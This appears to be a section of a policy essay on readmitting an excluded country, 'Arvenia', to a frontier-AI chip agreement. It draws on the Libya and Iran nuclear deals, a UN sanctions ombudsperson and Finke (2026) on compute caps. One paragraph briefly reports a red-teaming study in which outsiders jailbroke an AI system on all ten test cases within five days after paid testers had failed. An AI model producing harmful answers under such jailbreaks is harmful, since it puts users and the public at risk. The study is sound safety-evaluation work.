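In December 2003 Libya promised to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It shipped out centrifuge parts and bomb designs within months. The United States lifted its sanctions in stages and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Both governments mostly kept this narrow bargain, although Libya's next government found chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi had never declared.

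In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. NATO intervened because Gaddafi's forces were attacking civilians, and the 2003 bargain had not included a promise to protect him. North Korea nevertheless said that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Libya could not quickly rebuild the weapons programme it had given up, whereas Western governments could reverse their concessions in a day.

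The 2015 agreement with Iran was far more detailed. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and close inspection. In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. Under the agreement's "snapback" provision, any participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member wanted them back.

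The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Renewed US sanctions threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and the French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project there. European governments still supported the agreement but could not deliver most of the promised trade. From 2019, Iran broke one limit after another. In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. UN sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China disputed their validity.

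The snapback was a clever way to make the threat of renewed sanctions believable, but nothing comparable protected Iran's sanctions relief when the other side broke its promise. In a chip agreement, a supplier that stopped deliveries when inspectors had found no violation could lose a deposit, as a buyer that cheated would.

### What Arvenia would have to show

An excluded country or company first needs a published list of what it must do to get back in. For an undeclared training run, the list might include a full account of the run, a regulator with the power to stop the next one, and repairs to any disabled monitoring equipment. Inspectors can check all of these, whereas it is much harder to define what would make Arvenia's developers safe.

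Deciding when to relax limits that apply to everyone poses a similar difficulty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among NATO countries and China to cap the computing used in training, and asks what should allow them to raise it. The arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed offer little help, because they mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave rather than how members would know they had achieved their aim.

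Finke judges each possible condition by how accurately it tracks the danger, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it and whether it has worked before. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and it lets developers prepare for a burst of training the day after it passes. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be a more accurate condition, but nobody has defined how much progress is enough.

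A test can look more precise than it is. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let outsiders try, several succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke also considers lifting the limits after a period without AI accidents, but warns that someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. A clean record would be even weaker evidence of safety for an excluded country such as Arvenia, which may have had no accidents only because it had no chips.

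Finke would postpone the hardest decision, setting the conditions for relaxing the cap. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. The notice is short so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

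This is sensible for a group that has never had such an agreement, but it would suit Arvenia badly, because an excluded country cannot plan its reforms around conditions that may appear in five years. A chip scheme would do better to publish checkable requirements now, revise them on fixed dates, and judge Arvenia by the version in force when it lost access.

### Returning in stages

Arvenia could start with access that suppliers can easily withdraw. The periods and quantities here are invented:

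1. For six months, Arvenian developers may rent supervised computers in member countries.
2. For the next year, Arvenia may buy up to 5,000 chips fitted with monitoring equipment, and inspectors may visit without notice.
3. For two more years, it may place normal orders but receives twice the usual number of inspections.

The early stages limit what Arvenia could gain by cheating again, but they deter it only if it believes the later stages will come. With three years of exclusion, as in the earlier examples, inspectors would have to catch Arvenia every time to deter it if it expected only rented computing worth 4 a year, but a 14 per cent chance of detection would be enough if it expected full access worth 10. A supplier that keeps extending the first stage out of caution therefore gives Arvenia more reason to cheat.

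Companies should be able to start regaining access before their government finishes its reforms. A careful Arvenian developer could rent supervised computers under a foreign regulator's rules. That would also give the reforms a supporter within Arvenia. However, the government might stop reforming once its favourite company had what it needed. Barring chip purchases until the country itself qualified would keep some pressure on the government.

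### Who opens the door

Suppliers should not be the only judges of whether Arvenia has reformed, because they gain or lose from the answer. But if a body decides by consensus, one hostile member can keep a country out forever.

The United Nations has dealt with a similar problem in its sanctions on people and companies linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2008 the European Union's highest court objected that people on the sanctions list had no fair way to challenge their inclusion. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, this takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or a member refers the case to the Council. Most completed cases have ended in removal.

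A chip agreement could use the same default. Once inspectors reported that Arvenia had met the requirements, its access would return after 60 days unless most members voted against it. The inspectors should also have a deadline for starting work. Thailand waited more than nine years to regain its American aviation grade, although the final reassessment took about five months.

The United States would almost certainly insist on keeping the power to refuse chips on national security grounds. The scheme could allow that but require the United States to say openly when it was refusing for that reason, and the inspectors would still publish their finding on safety. Arvenia would then at least know that it had passed, and other suppliers could decide for themselves whether to sell to it.

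Appeals matter because some exclusions will rest on false alarms. A panel of technical experts and judges could review the evidence within 60 days and order compensation if the inspectors had been wrong. Chip shipments should stay suspended during the appeal, or a guilty country would appeal to gain time to stockpile chips. Access to rented computing power could continue under supervision.

### The model that Arvenia already trained

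By the time Arvenia applies to return, it may have trained a frontier model on smuggled or Chinese chips without any of the required tests. If it were told to delete the model, nobody could be sure that it had. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, inspectors compared its production records with its remaining uranium to see whether any was missing. That kind of check wouldn't reveal a hidden copy of a model, because copying the weights doesn't use up or remove anything that inspectors could find missing.

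Deletion might also cost too much to be a useful condition. Suppose the model earns Arvenia 8 a year, and renewed access would bring it 7 a year after compliance costs. Arvenia would stay out if it had to delete the model, but would return if it could keep the model by spending 2 a year on testing and safeguards.

But letting Arvenia keep everything would reward the breach, and other members would notice. A compromise is a short amnesty for models that Arvenia declares, along with all their known copies and training records. Each model would have to pass the same tests as a new one before anyone could use it, and Arvenia could pay part of its earnings into the inspection fund. Any dangerous model that Arvenia could not make safe would have to stay offline in a guarded facility. Hiding a model would bring a much longer exclusion than declaring one, so a government unsure whether inspectors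 knew about a model would have reason to declare it.

Declared models could still pass their abilities to undeclared ones through distillation, and inspectors would have trouble proving that this had happened. If Arvenia had already published a model's weights, it could not recall them, even if it cooperated fully. It could then help most by sharing everything it knows about the model's dangers early, so that other countries can prepare their defences.
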